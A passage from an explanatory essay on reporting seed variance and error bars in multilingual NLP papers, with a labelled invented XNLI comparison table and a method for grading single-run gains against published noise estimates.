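*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) objects that a checklist "verifies intention, not execution", because an author who invented the results can still answer "yes" to every item. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an audit in which authors declare which tables and figures others can reproduce, and an AI agent runs the submitted code, reports mismatches and lists what it couldn't verify. Such an audit can catch a wrong number,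 but it can't show that a correctly reported single run was typical unless the budget allows the model to be trained again.

### What error bars mean in recent papers

The following papers are examples of different practices and don't show how common each one is. In the transfer studies described earlier, Veitsman and colleagues' error bars show variation across three fine-tuning seeds, while Goworek and Dubossarsky's show variation across languages.

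Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*, trained a language model by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems in one to eight languages. Their accuracy plot has a 95 percent confidence band for a curve fitted across models with different numbers of training languages. The band doesn't show how much the accuracy of any one model would change if they trained it again.

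Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, fine-tuned 21 models on English for five tasks. They tried three to five learning rates for each model and task and kept the one with the best validation accuracy. To test whether a measure of shared representations predicts transfer, they calculated p-values by shuffling transfer scores between models. Seed noise matters less for this test than for ranking two methods, because the average transfer scores of six representative models range from 41 to 67 percent. It would matter for a claim that the model with 67 percent transfers better than the one with 65.

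*Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs no training. It shifts and rotates a model's internal vectors for a claim in another language to match those for English. The researchers split 1,500 claims once, used half to fit the method and choose which layers to change, and scored the other half once. There are no training seeds to vary, but repeating the random split would show how much the result depends on it. The choice of layers also uses true-or-false labels for claims in each target language, so the method isn't strictly zero-shot.

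The answer on a checklist can be a poor guide to what a paper did:

| Paper | Answer on error bars | What the paper reports |
|---|---|---|
| Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* | Yes | Standard errors over prompts, with one fixed generation seed |
| *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) | Yes | Standard deviations over seeds, with the number of seeds for every condition |
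| Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram (2024), in *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* | No | No repeated experiments, because of the cost, but a permutation test with a stated threshold |
| *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) | No | Averages over three seeds, and the best result of each method |

Davey and colleagues trained no models and measured the similarity between models' answers, so standard errors over prompts suit their study. Those would be the wrong error bars for a claim about a training method. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* labels its standard deviations well but calculates them by dividing by n instead of n − 1. For use in a t-test, they need to be multiplied by √(n/(n − 1)), which is 1.12 for five seeds and 1.41 for two.

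### A results table for one comparison

Suppose a researcher compares a new method with plain fine-tuning on XNLI. All the numbers in this example are invented. Before training, she chose the average over three languages as her main result. She used different seeds for the two methods.

| Run | German | Thai | Swahili | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, seed 1 | 76.1 | 71.0 | 64.4 | 70.5 |
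| Baseline, seed 2 | 76.5 | 72.0 | 65.4 | 71.3 |
| Baseline, seed 3 | 75.9 | 70.4 | 63.7 | 70.0 |
| Baseline, seed 4 | 76.4 | 71.6 | 65.0 | 71.0 |
| Baseline, seed 5 | 76.1 | 71.5 | 64.5 | 70.7 |
| New method, seed 6 | 76.2 | 72.1 | 66.5 | 71.6 |
| New method, seed 7 | 75.8 | 71.3 | 65.9 | 71.0 |
| New method, seed 8 | 76.3 | 72.9 | 67.4 | 72.2 |
| New method, seed 9 | 76.0 | 71.7 | 66.2 | 71.3 |
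| New method, seed 10 | 76.2 | 72.5 | 67.0 | 71.9 |
| **Baseline, mean ± standard deviation** | 76.2 ± 0.2 | 71.3 ± 0.6 | 64.6 ± 0.6 | 70.7 ± 0.5 |
| **New method, mean ± standard deviation** | 76.1 ± 0.2 | 72.1 ± 0.6 | 66.6 ± 0.6 | 71.6 ± 0.5 |
| **Gain** | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.0 | +0.9 |
| **95 percent interval (Welch)** | −0.4 to 0.2 | −0.1 to 1.7 | 1.1 to 2.9 | 0.2 to 1.6 |

A second table describes how she produced the scores.

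| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and data | XLM-R base, 392,702 English training pairs, 5,010 test pairs per language |
| What differs between runs | Starting weights of the task layer, data order, dropout |
| Tuning | Four learning rates per method, one run each, chosen by English development accuracy |
| Checkpoint | Best English development accuracy, with no target-language labels |
| Excluded runs | None |
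| Compute | 2 GPU-hours per baseline run and 3 per run of the new method; 45 for all 18 runs, plus 15 for abandoned pilots |

These entries cover most of what Krishnamachari regards as the minimum: the number of runs, the seeds, the hardware, and the tuning procedure for both the baseline and the new method. The researcher should also name the type of GPU and release her code. The *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* asks for the exact number of runs and the average runtime. Ulmer and colleagues recommend publishing the models' predictions, which would let readers resample the test items without training anything.

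With only the last column, a paper might say: "Our method significantly outperforms fine-tuning across languages and sets a new state of the art." The average gain is significant, but "across languages" is wrong, because German shows no gain and the interval for Thai includes zero. Only Swahili passes Holm's procedure. The table has no other published methods in it either, so it can't support "state of the art". A sentence that fits the results would be:

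"Over five runs per method, our method raised XLM-R base's average XNLI accuracy in German, Thai and Swahili by 0.9 points (95 percent interval 0.2 to 1.6). Most of the gain came from Swahili (+2.0). The result for Thai is inconclusive, and any gain in German is probably below 0.3 points."

### Judging a gain from one run

Many papers give only one score per method. A reader can still judge the gain roughly, using someone else's measurement of the noise.

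1. Find a published standard deviation over seeds, σ, for the same model, task and language. If the gain is in an average over languages, look for the standard deviation of that average.
2. Divide the gain by √2σ, the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs.
3. Check whether both methods had the same base model, data, tuning budget and checkpoint rule, and whether either score is the best of several runs. A baseline score copied from another paper needs particular care, since published scores for the same mBERT baseline differed by up to 16.7 points.
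4. Grade the claim with the table below. If the comparison was unfair, or the paper doesn't give enough detail to tell, grade it no higher than "worth retesting".

| Gain divided by √2σ | Chance of a gap this large between equal methods | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | More than 32% | Little or no evidence of a gain |
| 1 to 2 | 5 to 32% | Worth retesting |
| Above 2 | Less than 5% | Seed noise is a poor explanation |

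The boundary of 2 assumes that σ is well known. If it comes from only five runs, 2.8 is a safer boundary.

Suppose a paper reports Swahili XNLI scores of 49.0 percent for the baseline and 50.2 percent for a new method, a gain of 1.2 points, each from a single mBERT fine-tuning run. Keung and colleagues' ten reruns of plain fine-tuning ranged from 47.8 to 50.9 percent, so one method could have produced both scores. That range gives a σ of about 1.0 point. The standard deviation of the difference between two runs is then √2σ, or about 1.4 points, and the reported gain is 0.85 times that. If the two methods were equally good, their scores would differ by at least 1.2 points in about 40 percent of such comparisons, and the new method would be ahead by that much in about 20 percent.

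According to the paper, its authors also tried five learning rates for the new method but used the default for the baseline. This would favour the new method, though the reader can't tell by how much. The claim gets the lowest grade. The method may still work, since a true gain of 1.2 points would often produce the same scores.

The same gain would get a different grade elsewhere. The table uses the mBERT standard deviations from Wu's thesis and assumes a fair comparison.

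| Where the 1.2-point gain occurs | σ | Gain divided by √2σ | Chance between equal methods | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, English | 0.3 | 2.8 | 0.5% | Seed noise is a poor explanation |
| XNLI, typical language | 0.8 | 1.1 | 29% | Worth retesting |
| XNLI, Spanish | 1.2 | 0.7 | 48% | Little or no evidence |
| Named entities, typical language | 1.3 | 0.7 | 51% | Little or no evidence |
| Named entities, Arabic | 2.9 | 0.3 | 77% | Little or no evidence |

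The English result only just reaches the stricter boundary of 2.8. The ratio would fall to 2.4 if σ were actually 0.35, and an estimate of σ from five runs can easily be off by that much.

Papers rarely publish the right σ for a gain in a benchmark average, but the typical standard deviation of a single language can be a cautious substitute. If a 1.2-point gain is an average over XNLI's fourteen target languages, the ratio is 1.1 when the languages share all their noise, 1.4 when the correlation between them is 0.5, and 4.0 when they share none. Without evidence about the correlation, the appropriate grade for such a claim is "worth retesting".

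When no one has estimated σ, the standard deviation between training runs, a reader can calculate how small it would have to be. A gain exceeds twice √2σ only if σ is below the gain divided by 2.8. Yang and colleagues compared two models trained on the same number of examples, either all in English or divided between English, Russian and French. Average accuracy over eleven languages was 57.13 percent with English only and 58.38 percent with three languages, a gain of 1.25 points. If these are single runs, σ for the average would have to be below 0.44 points for the gain to exceed that threshold. With fewer training examples, English and Russian together beat English alone by 2.05 points. The two gains average 1.65 points, and since they come from four separately trained models, a σ below about 0.8 would be enough. Using the same number of examples makes this a fair test of whether extra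 languages help, and the two results agree, but someone still has to measure σ. Verma's figure of about 5 points for reinforcement learning is a reason for caution, but it comes from other models and tests, so it can't establish whether σ is small enough here.

### Do repeated runs favour well-funded groups?

Ulmer and colleagues acknowledge that only the best-funded labs can afford to repeat experiments on the largest models, and that repeating them uses more energy. Even without training any models, Ahuja and colleagues used eight high-end GPUs for 362 hours, or about 2,900 GPU-hours. Running everything five times would take about 14,500. If reviewers demanded five seeds for every paper, many groups could no longer publish work on large models.

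One reply is that accepting single runs still favors rich groups, because they can train many variants and publish the best, while a poor group can afford only one attempt. Ulmer and colleagues also point out that without repeated runs, it is hard to tell whether a larger model's result is progress or a fluke. Exempting expensive experiments from repeated runs therefore weakens the evidence for the results that other groups are least able to check.

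A group that can afford only one run per method can still report its result honestly without more runs. It can describe the gain as a difference between two trained models, give a published noise estimate if there is one, and leave the general claim to later work. This follows the rules of both venues, which ask authors to be open about single runs and accept cost as a reason for them.

A laboratory can also help other groups estimate σ by training a common baseline twenty times and publishing every score. Releasing the weights of a single run helps less, because one run gives no measure of seed noise. Some groups could also shift runs from tuning to final training. In the invented comparison, eight of the 18 runs went on tuning. A researcher who tries twenty settings and then trains once could often do several final runs instead by trying fewer settings.

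Confirming a small gain still takes many runs. Detecting half a point on a typical XNLI language takes about 40 per method, and a group that can't run that many will lose out if reviewers mainly reward new top scores. Ulmer and colleagues blame these incentives, and argue that a more detailed paper also gives reviewers more to criticise. Magnusson and colleagues found that submissions with more "yes" answers were generally accepted more often, although better papers may simply report more. Ulmer and colleagues discuss a proposal for reviewers to judge the research question and method first, and the analysis of the results second. A small group could then get credit for a fair comparison of two methods even if it had too few runs to tell which was better.
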